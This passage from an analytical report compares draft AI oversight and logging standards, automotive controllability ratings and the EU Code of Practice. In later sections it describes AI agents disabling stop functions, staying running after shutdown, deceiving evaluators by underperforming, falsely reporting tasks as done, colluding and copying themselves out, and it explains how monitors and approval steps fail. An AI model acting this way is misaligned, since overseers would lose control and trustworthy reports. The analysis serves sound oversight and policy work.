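| Ability in Article 14 | Related headings in draft Part 3 | What a provider would probably have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Training material; continuous monitoring measures | Documents and features |
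| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias | A process, and perhaps a measured result |
| Interpret the output | Output interpretation support | A feature |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Disregard; override; reverse | A feature for each |
| Intervene or stop | Safe state transition | A feature, perhaps with a time limit |

The reaction timeframe requirement could produce a measured result if the final standard makes providers show that real overseers can act within that time. If providers only have to state the timeframe, it is a documentation requirement, and a provider could correctly record that its overseers have four seconds to respond even if they usually need ten.

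The same distinction matters for automation bias, the only subject in the contents list with a clause on testing. A provider could show recruiters 100 recommendations, ten of them deliberately wrong, and count how many of the ten they catch. A standard that required a measured result would set a pass mark, such as catching at least eight. If the standard only required the provider to run the test and keep the results, a system whose users caught one error out of ten could still conform.

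The clause on testing takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed method. The provider would also have to choose the test conditions. Recruiters who know they are being tested, and have a quiet afternoon for it, will probably catch more mistakes than in a normal week.

The draft goes into more detail on remote biometric identification. It includes a technical barrier against unreviewed identifications, mechanisms to keep reviewers independent, and requirements for their competence. An assessor can test the barrier by trying to get a name out of the system before anyone has confirmed the match. Independence matters because a second reviewer who can see the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

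### What the logs would record

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, because a log may contain evidence of whether anyone was paying attention, while a stop button leaves none. The standards bodies are writing two documents on how to record these events.

The first is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO and CEN have had an agreement since 1991 to avoid duplicating work. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 connects it to European law. The draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 among its normative references, so some of the international text becomes part of the European requirements.

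The draft of the international standard in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) copies TS 8200's definitions of a controller, a control point, and the engagement, disengagement and transfer of control. Two companies that log a transfer of control could therefore use the same terms, which would make their records easier to compare.

The draft groups the triggers for a log entry into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. A software error is an operation trigger. Model drift, a gradual decline in how well a model fits its data, is an automated monitoring trigger. A person overriding a decision can trigger an entry under human oversight.

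The draft gives providers a lot of discretion over what to record. They must consider risk when deciding which events are relevant and which to log, and they must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. They must also specify any interaction with human controllers and what the system does if the log runs out of memory. Most of these requirements concern process and documentation, but the logs must also represent events accurately, which an assessor can test by causing an event and looking for the entry.

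According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and what matters can change later. Logging also costs money and can slow the system down.

The European draft puts this in legal terms. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page includes a sample of Part 1, under which a system "shall" be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. The provider decides how much traceability the system needs by answering questions about the possible harm, starting with whether any of the harm is irreversible. If so, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its cause. For example, doctors may find a tumour three years after a system overlooked it, so a hospital that deleted the log after six months would have lost the record of the error.

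Part 1 also defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen. This helps oversight, because a system's failure to respond to a stop instruction may be the most important entry in the log.

The draft defines traceability more modestly. In the context of Article 12, it means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system conformed to the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects older applicants could meet both conditions, since it might have rejected them ever since it went on sale. Other clauses call for logging events that help to analyse possible harm to fundamental rights, so the draft as a whole goes further than this definition. But the sample doesn't require a log to contain the system's reasons for a decision, which IEEE 7001 calls for at level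 4 for accident investigators.

Logs could nevertheless provide some of the measurements missing elsewhere. Suppose the hiring tool records when a recruiter opens a recommendation and what she does with it. Over a month she accepts 996 out of 1,000 recommendations, after an average of three seconds each. The recommendations may have been excellent, so this doesn't prove she was careless. But three seconds is too short to read a CV, so the figures would give an inspector good reason to ask how the company organises its oversight, which checking only for an override button would not.

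This works only if the provider chose to log those events and someone looks at the results. Part 1 has a clause on events that help deployers monitor a system. For biometric identification, it also has a clause on recording who took part in a review, which would help establish whether two different people had checked a match.

### Where the drafts stand

None of these documents appears to have reached final publication by December 2026. A company can use the drafts to prepare, but it can't claim to conform to a finished standard.

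| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft; German comment period closed in February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft stage by June 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; enquiry began on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |

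During an enquiry, national bodies collect comments and vote on a draft. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British edition of the oversight draft released for comment, is dated 30 July 2026, and DIN published the German edition on 7 August. The committee now has to address the comments, which may change the requirements.

Less is public about Part 2, which covers transparency. Transparency matters for oversight because people can't judge an output they don't understand. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes Part 2 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for transparency, in almost the same words as the other parts. The description doesn't make clear whether Part 2 will have levels like those of IEEE 7001 or a single set of requirements for everyone.

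CEN forecasts publication of Part 1 on 30 May 2027. Even if the committee keeps to that date, companies would have only about six months before the first high-risk duties apply, and the Commission would still have to cite the standard. Judging by the record so far, there may be delays.

### Who should define oversight?

The Act leaves much of the detail to these committees, but the lawyers Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024) argue in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique* that legislators should decide whether a system needs human oversight, what oversight means and how strict it has to be.

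They base this on a principle from the EU's Court of Justice, which reserves the essential rules on a subject for the legislature. Essential rules are those that involve political choices, and legal scholars generally include questions of fundamental rights among them. Whether a machine may refuse someone a loan without a human looking at the case is surely such a question. Engineers can measure how often the machine and a bank clerk make mistakes, but a society might want the clerk to decide even if the machine is somewhat more accurate.

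Private committees write standards by consensus, whereas parliaments pass laws through a democratic process. Laws are also free to read, but readers usually have to pay for standards. In Germany, the draft standard on human oversight costs at least €105.20. Access may be changing, since in March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of public access to the full text of toy safety standards.

Ho-Dac and Martinez criticise the Act for not expressly defining human oversight. They find three elements of it across the Act: understanding the system, monitoring it and intervening in it. They use these to define oversight as a competent person with the necessary training and authority being effectively able to supervise the system, interpret its output and give it instructions, including to stop. A definition would help to exclude things that only resemble oversight. For instance, someone who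 switches off a system for reasons unrelated to any serious risk is not necessarily overseeing it.

There is a good case for leaving much of the work of defining human oversight to standards. The concept is still immature and varies with context, so a definition fixed in law might fit surgery but be useless for credit scoring. Legislators also try not to name particular techniques, because the law would soon be out of date. A committee can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend an act, and an international standard can give a developer in Canada and a customer in France the same vocabulary. More human control also isn't always safer. Aviation has reduced manual operation over the years to improve safety, and people who understand such trade-offs are more likely to sit on a technical committee than in a parliament.

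Their compromise lets a standard add detail to the legal duty or make it stricter, but not weaken it. They also hoped the European standard on oversight would supply the missing definition. It may well do so, since the draft has about two pages of terms on human oversight.

This division of labour is sensible but hard to maintain, because some technical details involve political choices. Someone has to decide how long a reaction time is acceptable, when real-time intervention counts as infeasible, and how much risk a provider may leave to its customers. These decisions determine whether a person can step in before a system harms someone, and the draft's contents list has a clause on each of them.

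The draft's retrospective reviews would be a good test of the compromise. If a school uses a system to suggest exam marks, reviewing the marks before releasing them seems a reasonable way to comply with Article 14. If the final standard also accepted a monthly review as the only oversight of a system whose mistakes nobody can undo, it would weaken the legal duty, and the Commission would have good reason not to cite the standard.

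## Can people intervene in time when the controls exist?

A working stop function doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it in time. The person in charge may be tired, busy or new to the job, and the definition of controllability in ISO/IEC TS 8200 doesn't mention these factors. The car industry defines the term differently.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time, possibly with outside help. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, notes that these people can include the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle. If a fault makes a car swerve and most drivers would correct it too late, the car is hard to control under ISO 26262, even if its steering wheel and brakes still work.

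### How ISO 26262 rates drivers

Engineers using ISO 26262 start with a hazardous event, such as a steering failure on a motorway. They rate how badly it could hurt someone (severity, S0 to S3), how often drivers are in that situation (exposure, E0 to E4), and how many drivers could avoid the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, from the truck platooning project ENSEMBLE, sets out the controllability classes.

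| Class | Description | Drivers able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage given |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D having the strictest requirements. Events below A are labelled QM, for "quality management", and need no special safety measures. ISO 26262 gives the results in a lookup table, but if every rating is at least 1, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

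NHTSA, the US road safety agency, applied this method to automated lane centering, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. In one scenario, the system cuts out at high speed on an interstate highway, and the car may then leave the road and hit something solid. Drivers often travel at high speed on interstates (E4) and the crash could kill them (S3), but NHTSA rated the event as simply controllable (C1). The total is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the event gets ASIL B.

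That rating is for a low level of automation, where the driver still does much of the driving. Suppose instead that the car lets drivers look at their phones and that fewer than 90% of them would steer back in time. The rating then becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the event gets ASIL D, even though the electronics and the road are the same.

NHTSA also treats a badly managed handover between the driver and the system as a separate hazard. It rates this hazard C2 during a manoeuvre, presumably because the driver may not know who is steering. By comparison, it gives a rating of C0 when lane centering cuts out at high speed while the driver is already making a manoeuvre.

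### Where the percentages come from

Engineers often have to estimate these percentages. Van Eikema Hommes explains that testing people on every new design takes a lot of time and money. Engineers also assign the ratings early in a project, before they have designed the warnings and displays that drivers will react to.

A wrong estimate can leave a potentially fatal event without special safety measures. In an example from the same assessment, a driver leaves a highway with adaptive cruise control on, and the system can't slow the car enough for a tight exit ramp. A possible collision with the car in front is rated S3. Leaving a highway is rated E2, and the standard's examples suggest C0 or C1 when a driver assistance system is unavailable. These ratings give QM, which requires no special measures, but it is unclear what evidence supports the assumption that drivers could avoid the crash.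 The final level might still be higher, because ISO 26262 uses the worst scenario for each hazard.

Van Eikema Hommes says that when good data are missing, the most conservative approach is to rate events by severity alone. Some people in the industry object that this could make cars more expensive.

The 3 ÷ *n* rule from the warehouse example gives the amount of testing a rating would need. About 30 drivers would all have to avoid the harm to support C2, and about 300 to support C1. The drivers would also need to resemble the people who buy the car, so the company couldn't just use 300 of its own engineers.

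The ENSEMBLE project avoided this problem by specifying its drivers. For a planned demonstration of trucks following each other on public roads, it assumed trained, alert experts who would drive for about three hours. It allowed them 1.8 seconds to react to unexpected braking: 0.4 seconds for the truck ahead to reach full braking, 0.45 to realise that something was wrong, and 0.95 to respond. Those assumptions are reasonable for a demonstration, but an ordinary driver at the end of a long shift might need longer, and the controllability ratings would then have to change.

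### Why the same person can be fast or slow

Reaction times vary widely even for something as familiar as braking. *Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018) cites research in which they ranged from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds. Some drivers brake too little or too late, and others release the pedal.

The two engineers worked for Protean Electric, which makes motors that fit inside a car's wheels. If one motor fails, the car pulls to one side, and the company needed to know whether drivers could cope. In 89 trial runs with deliberately triggered faults, the drivers coped, and their reaction times were generally below half a second. In one recorded run, the driver began to correct the steering after about 0.2 seconds and finished after about 0.5.

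Ellims and Monkhouse attribute this to reflexes. A failed motor feels like a gust of wind, which drivers have corrected for many times. They take longer to respond to an unfamiliar signal. When one of the two first saw flashing amber lights used as an emergency stop signal, working out what they meant took at least a second, probably several times as long as correcting for a gust of wind would have taken.

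People who oversee AI systems can rarely rely on reflexes. A loan officer has no trained response to a subtly wrong credit score, so the times from the motor tests are a poor guide to how fast she would notice one. The tests do show that people can be excellent emergency controllers when the problem is familiar and the right response is automatic. Accident statistics tend to understate this ability because they leave out the crashes that drivers avoided.

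### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have studied handovers from machines to people most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves part of the time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from an alert or a critical event on the road to the driver's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button.

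The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 91 metres. Averages for the studies' 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, which measures the spread between conditions, not between individual drivers.

Drivers in the slowest condition took almost 20 seconds to take over, probably because a 60-second countdown gave them little reason to hurry. Take-over time depends on motivation as well as ability, so a slow response in a relaxed experiment doesn't prove that someone would be slow in an emergency.

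Many of the individual experiments changed one condition and kept the rest the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences:

| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 second |
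| Adding an alert where there was none | −0.58 seconds |
| Audible alert instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 seconds |

The result for audible alerts comes from five or fewer studies, so it is less certain than most of the others. Age had no consistent effect on how quickly drivers responded.

Almost all the experiments took place in simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator are in no danger, and they know that the researchers will probably ask them to do something. Drivers who have gone three months without an alert might well take longer to respond.

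Averages can also hide the slow drivers who are most at risk. Suppose nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and a tenth takes 9 seconds. If the car needs someone within 5 seconds, the average of 2.7 seconds looks safe, but one driver in ten crashes. Martens and Zhang (2020), who both took part in the meta-analysis, give a similar warning about it in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. They say that individual times could be much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers. They also note that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and steers into the next lane would still be recorded as taking over quickly.

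### Approving what a machine proposes

Drivers in these experiments usually knew when to act. They received an alert in 486 of the 520 conditions, and in the rest the cue was an event on the road. Someone who checks a lender's decisions or approves an AI agent's actions often gets no signal because the software hasn't detected the mistake, so most of their job is to notice it.

Military planners have faced this problem for years. In a statement to an international expert group on autonomous weapons, the US argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgment (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). The US was defending its own policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control". But the argument is sound, and it also applies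 to an office worker clicking "approve".

An AI agent might ask a programmer for permission before it runs a command. If it asks 120 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check properly, she would spend four hours a day checking. If she gave each request five seconds, she would spend ten minutes, which her employer would probably prefer, having bought the agent to save time. The approval button works in both cases, so an assessor who tested only the button couldn't tell whether she was checking the requests properly.

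Automation bias makes this worse. Having the agent explain each request may not help, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers, while sources reduced it. If the result carries over to agents, a request to delete files should come with a list of the files rather than an explanation of why deleting them is sensible. But the participants were judging answers, not approving actions, so someone should test this on programmers before relying on it.

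Measuring how many harmful requests an approver catches is harder than measuring a reaction time. An assessor can plant harmful requests among the real ones, but if one request in ten is harmful, the approver will soon become suspicious and check everything. If one in 1,000 is harmful, as might happen in ordinary use, the assessor needs 30,000 requests to collect 30 harmful ones, which takes 250 working days at 120 requests a day.

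A compromise would be to plant one harmful request every second working day, or one in 240 requests, which would give the assessor 30 results after 60 working days. The programmer should know that a test is under way but not which requests belong to it, and the planted commands must do nothing if she approves them. If she catches 27 of the 30, her measured catch rate is 90%, but with so few results the true rate could plausibly be from about 75% to 98%.

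Requiring a person to approve every action isn't necessarily safer than requiring no approval. Van Eikema Hommes mentions hazardous situations in aviation that arose when operators of partly automated systems lost track of what the automation was doing. A company that removes human approval at least knows that it has to make the machine safe by other means. If a person reviews each action, the engineers may assume that the reviewer will catch mistakes, while the reviewer assumes that the engineers have already prevented them.

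### What this means for the cost of control transfer

TS 8200 counts time as part of the cost of transferring control, but only some of that time depends on the machine. In the warehouse example, the console and fleet software took one of the 12 seconds and the supervisor took the other 11.

A test of the interface alone would accurately measure that one second. The result would be a useful minimum, since no supervisor can take over faster than the software allows, but a poor estimate of the full transfer time. Halving the software's delay would save half a second, while an audible alert might save more than a second if warehouse supervisors respond to sound as drivers do.

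Handover time therefore depends on the person, the task and the machine. The same driver in the same car needs longer to take over while holding a phone and less time on the second attempt, so a manufacturer can't give a single handover time for the machine.

TS 8200 defines controllability as a property of the machine and leaves the people to other documents. This is reasonable, because the maker of a warehouse robot, for example, doesn't know who will supervise it. The definition is adequate for checking whether a stop function exists, but not for assessing the cost of transferring control, most of which may depend on the customer's staff.

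A useful claim about handover time would therefore include the conditions. For the warehouse, the claim might be that supervisors with two days' training who each look after ten robots take control within 15 seconds in 99% of cases. This follows the best feature of the ISO 26262 classes, which are based on the share of people who succeed instead of their average time. If the warehouse later gives each supervisor forty robots, the claim no longer applies, and somebody has to repeat the test.

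Having ten supervisors take over 30 times each would produce 300 results cheaply, but most would come from people with far more recent practice than they would have in normal work. This matters because drivers were a second faster on average the second time. The trials also wouldn't be independent, since one slow supervisor would produce 30 slow results. For rare emergencies, each person's first attempt is probably the most informative, which makes the test expensive because it needs many more people. Regular drills are a sensible alternative, because they make supervisors faster and produce data on first attempts after a gap of some weeks.

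### Could an automatic stop replace the person?

If people are slow and inattentive, a machine could intervene instead. TS 8200 allows this because its controllers don't have to be human, and software can send a stop instruction long before a supervisor reacts. The US statement on weapons similarly says that automation can itself put human judgment into effect. People then exercise that judgment earlier, when they decide what the system may do and how to test it.

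Driverless cars and trucks may have nobody on board to take over, so they largely have to rely on automatic fallbacks. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a measure called transferability, which describes how well a vehicle can switch from its main driving system to a fallback that brings it to a safe state. The fallback must finish before the fault becomes dangerous, and it must not create new hazards.

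The proposal has four classes, from T0 for a seamless fallback to T3 for no working fallback. For each claim, a company would record how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a safe condition, where it stopped, and how often it succeeded. The company would also have to specify the type of fault and the driving conditions.

Shinde and colleagues then compare the class that the design promises with the class that tests support:

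gap = achievable class − designed class.

Suppose a company claims that its truck is designed to stop reliably on the hard shoulder (T1). On a road where parked vehicles often block the shoulder, tests might support only a stop in the lane (T2). The gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the company would have to qualify its claim, test further, or keep the truck off such roads. A gap of two or more would make the claim invalid for those conditions. TS 8200 could use a similar comparison to expose stop functions that work in the design documents but not in roadworks in wet weather.

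An automatic stop works only if the system detects the problem that should trigger it. A lost radio signal is easy to detect, and engineers can test the response by cutting the signal. A bad decision by a system whose components are all working is much harder to detect. If an AI agent deletes the wrong customer's records with a valid password, nothing has malfunctioned and no error message appears. Van Eikema Hommes criticises ISO 26262 for a similar gap, because it defines hazards as the result of malfunctions and may miss dangerous interactions between parts that work as intended.

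A separate monitoring program could check each action, but it would make mistakes too. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones would almost certainly catch the harmful action, but also stop about 100 harmless ones. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but then the monitor would miss more harmful actions.

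Unnecessary stops can be dangerous. For its truck demonstration, ENSEMBLE analysed 43 combinations of a malfunction and a driving situation. Only two were serious enough to get an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and both involved a truck braking when it shouldn't, with other traffic close behind.

The company could instead have the monitor send doubtful actions to a person. This is probably better than asking her to approve all 10,000, since she would see only about 100 a day. But on most days, at most one of them would be harmful, and after a few weeks of false alarms she may well start approving actions without reading them.

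## Do these standards say anything about how an advanced model tends to behave?

How often someone has to stop an AI agent depends partly on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice. Neither TS 8200 nor IEEE 7001 appears to set any requirement for propensities. The European drafts on oversight and risk management could cover them but don't mention them. An EU code of practice for developers of the most advanced models lists ten propensities but sets no pass mark for any of them.

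### What "honest" covers in IEEE 7001

Winfield and colleagues explain that the IEEE 7001 working group chose not to consider artificial general intelligence or machine consciousness. The group expected someone to update the standard when that became necessary.

IEEE 7001 can still apply to advanced models, because the draft's examples of autonomous systems include chatbots. A company could therefore have today's most capable model graded against levels that the drafters wrote with the technology of 2021 in mind.

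The definition of transparency comes closest to describing how a model tends to behave, because it requires information to be honest. This covers information from the system as well as from its designers, so on a strict reading, a chatbot that lies about the reasons for its own decision apparently isn't transparent.

That is still much narrower than requiring a model to be honest, because the definition only covers information about the causes of the system's own actions, decisions and behaviour. If a chatbot tells a customer that her weak business plan is brilliant, the definition doesn't apply, because the chatbot is misleading her about the plan rather than about itself. The definition also concerns a single piece of information, while a propensity shows over many occasions. A model might give 49 honest explanations and one dishonest one, and the drafters' paper gives no rate of dishonest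 explanations at which a model would stop counting as transparent.

The drafters also seem to have been thinking about dishonest people. Their definition mentions designers because designers are responsible for providing the information. They also quote a British principle that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users". That principle concerns designers who deceive, for instance by building a toy that seems to love its owner. A model that learned to deceive during training, against its designers' wishes, is a different problem.

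One level does call for a particular behaviour. At level 1 for the general public, a system must identify itself as an autonomous system. A chatbot that tends to tell lonely users it is human would defeat the purpose of this rule, but an assessor would probably still pass it if a banner above the chat window identified it as an autonomous system.

### "Loss of control" and "system defection" in TS 8200

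Several phrases in TS 8200 sound as if they describe a model's tendencies. For example, a safe state must not lead to loss of control. Suppose an AI agent has worked out how to disable its stop function and is about to do so. Every control still works, but the state is unsafe by definition because it leads to loss of control.

This is the most generous reading of TS 8200, but it is very hard to apply. ISO/IEC recommends that people can observe a state and that testers can produce it on demand. "Docked" and "travelling" fit these recommendations, but "planning to disable the stop function" doesn't, because nobody can reliably read such a plan from a neural network and testers can't produce one on demand.

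ISO/IEC TS 8200 also classes uncertain states as unsafe. If this rule were applied literally, a designer who couldn't rule out a hidden plan would have to label every state of an advanced model unsafe, and the label would no longer help a controller decide when to intervene. The committee is very unlikely to have intended this.

Clause 5.1 also describes an AI system as one that "does not control itself but is controlled by an external agent". This is a statement about terminology, not a rule against AI that directs itself, and it doesn't make any system accept external control. The sentence begins by citing the definition of controllability in ISO/IEC 22989, and the next ones explain that the controlling part counts as external to the AI part.

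The oddest wording is in the note on the out of control state, which lists its causes as "communication interruption, system defection, resource limitation and security". "Defection" usually means deserting one's own side, and in game theory it means not cooperating, so a reader worried about advanced AI could take the note to mean that a system might disobey. The word "security" slightly supports this reading, since attackers act on purpose and the list is therefore not limited to accidents.

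"Defection" is much more likely to mean a malfunction than disobedience. The definition covers a system that "cannot" listen for or execute instructions, and a disobedient system could do both. TS 8200 also has other slips in its English, such as conditions that "can be considered for cause system state transition", so "defection" is probably a mistake for "defect". The mention is also only two words in a note, and a committee that wanted to introduce disobedient machines would surely have written more about them.

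The list of causes is open-ended, so the meaning of "defection" matters less than it seems. A model that cut its own radio link would put the system out of control under either meaning, though one that received the instruction and carried on with what it was doing would be harder to classify.

The conditions for controllability also focus on what a system can do, requiring that it "can accept and execute" a controller's instructions. Testing goes a little further, because an assessor who sends 200 stop instructions learns how the system tends to respond, at least under test conditions. But the test covers only responses to instructions, so it wouldn't reveal whether an agent hides its mistakes or collects passwords it doesn't need.

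The free part of TS 8200 contains no requirement about a model's goals, deception or resistance to being stopped. The paywalled part, which includes the requirements in clause 7.2 and the material on risk management and safety-critical design, might contain one. That seems unlikely, because none of those three subjects appears in the headings of the later clauses or among the 31 defined terms, which apply to the whole specification. A committee that set requirements on deception would normally define it.

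Unpredictable behaviour partly motivated TS 8200, but the freely available part of the text gives an assessor no reason to examine how a model tends to behave.

### The European drafts on oversight and risk

The draft European standard on human oversight appears similar. DIN's contents list for it has no heading for a model's goals, deception or resistance. The only tendency with its own headings is automation bias, which affects the people who oversee the system. A provider might still deal with the model's behaviour under the clause on identifying risk scenarios.

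Risk management standards are a more natural place to address propensities. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft for public comment numbered prEN 18228, describes a process in which a provider identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, reduces the risks and judges whether the remaining ones are acceptable. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The text may still change. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the German comment period as 11 September to 11 November 2026.

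A propensity could go through this process like any other hazard. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent sometimes marks a task as done when it isn't. The provider could record this as one of the system's "characteristics related to risks", which have their own clause. It could then estimate how often a patient would miss a treatment as a result, and test the agent to check the estimate.

The draft also has a clause on a hierarchy of risk control. In product safety, such a hierarchy usually means removing a hazard by design before adding guards or warnings. For the scheduling agent, it would mean trying to train the habit out before asking nurses to check every entry. If the final standard works this way, it could do more to change a model's propensities than a stop button can.

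But nothing in the free sample or the clause headings obliges a provider to look for such habits. CEN-CENELEC take their definition of an AI system from the AI Act, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", so they accept that a system may have objectives that nobody wrote down, but they don't give those objectives their own clause. An annex with examples of hazards might mention deceptive behaviour, but a provider could ignore the annex because it is only informative.

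The draft also "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers have to set objective criteria themselves, so one might accept an agent falsely reporting a task as done once in every 1,000 tasks, and another once in every 50. TS 8200 similarly lets users choose their own time limits, but a handover can be timed, whereas there is no agreed way to measure how often an agent misreports its work.

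### A document that does name propensities

The clearest contrast is the European Commission's Code of Practice, which is voluntary and isn't a technical standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the Commission released it on 10 July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk.

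The chapter describes propensities as inclinations or tendencies of a model to show some behaviours or patterns, and lists ten:

- misalignment with human intent
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive
- a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure the sources of information
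- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- lawlessness, which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have, or for the legally protected interests of others
- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or "power-seeking"
- "colluding" with other AI systems
- poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems.

The list includes unreliable performance and bias, familiar problems that would also concern a maker of credit-scoring software. It also includes collusion and resistance to changes in goals, which the standards do not cover. The quotation marks are in the original, probably because the drafters were uneasy about describing a model in terms of human motives.

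The chapter lists capabilities separately, including a model's ability to evade human oversight and to detect whether someone is evaluating it. A developer can therefore record how well a model can evade oversight separately from whether it tends to try.

"Loss of control" also has a broader meaning here than the out of control state in TS 8200. It is the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The listed causes include deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification, but not a broken radio link. It is one of four risks that every signatory has to analyse, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

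Even the security rules count AI models, as well as disgruntled employees, as possible insider threats, and they require developers to protect against a model that copies itself out of secure storage or sabotages their work. TS 8200, by contrast, treats the AI part as something to be controlled, and its freely available text doesn't discuss whether the AI might work against its controller.

### What developers have to do about them

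The ten propensities are potential sources of risk that a developer has to consider when working out how its model could cause serious harm. The list does not prohibit any of them.

The developer then writes scenarios for each risk, evaluates the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. In a loss-of-control scenario, for example, an agent that manages a company's servers might keep a copy of itself running after someone shuts it down. The developer may release the model only after finding the risks acceptable and reporting the results to the EU's AI Office.

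When evaluating a model, developers must minimise the risk that it deceives the testers, for instance by deliberately performing badly. They must also ensure that the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test, which they can show by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Evaluators get access to the model's chain of thought where appropriate, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must usually take part.

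This is far more than any of the standards requires, but it seems to let developers test only capabilities, because they have to assess "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances are things like access to tools). That is reasonable while a model is weak, since there is no need to test whether a model tends to copy itself if it can't. Once it can, skipping that test is hard to justify.

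The chapter also calls for evaluators to elicit the full range of a model's capabilities and propensities, an approach that suits capabilities better. To find out whether a model can write malware, a tester should push as hard as possible, because one success shows that it can. But if a tester gets a model to lie only on the 500th attempt, with a prompt designed for the purpose, the result shows that someone can make the model lie and little about how often it lies to ordinary users. The chapter partly addresses this problem by requiring evaluators to match the conditions in which people will use the model.

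### No threshold for any of the ten

The chapter doesn't supply a measure or threshold for any propensity. Developers define their own "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The tiers must be defined by capabilities and "may additionally incorporate model propensities".

Under the chapter, for example, a company may place a model in its second tier for loss of control once the model can run a week-long software project without help. A competitor may add a condition about how often the model resists correction in tests. In the first company's scheme, a model that conceals its errors in one project out of 1,000 is in the same tier as an equally skilled model that does so in one out of five.

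The propensity might still affect the outcome, because the company has to consider everything it learned from its evaluations when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It also has to leave a safety margin. But the company judges the risk itself, and it can describe the probability and severity of harm in words such as "moderate".

The exemption for models similar to an earlier, safe one is weaker still. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if the new model scores no higher on relevant capability benchmarks and there are "no known differences" in characteristics such as propensities that would materially increase the risk. A developer that hasn't measured propensities won't know of any differences in them, so that part of the condition won't stop it from using the exemption. The chapter calls for a wider safety margin when information is missing, but assumes that developers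 know their own models well enough.

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). This threshold determines who is covered, but it doesn't measure how a model behaves. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

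Even those companies can show that they comply with the Act without following the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Overview* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

### Intended and actual behaviour

The chapter does require developers to put in writing how they want a model to behave. This "model specification" must set out the principles the model should follow, which principles take priority, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a user writes anything).

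Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, points out that the Code sets no required level of detail for the principles in a model specification. For instance, an early version of Anthropic's specification for its Claude models had no principles on how independently the model should act, although this could affect the risk of loss of control. Chan argues that developers must include any detail that could significantly change the risks, because the AI Office needs it to judge their safety measures.

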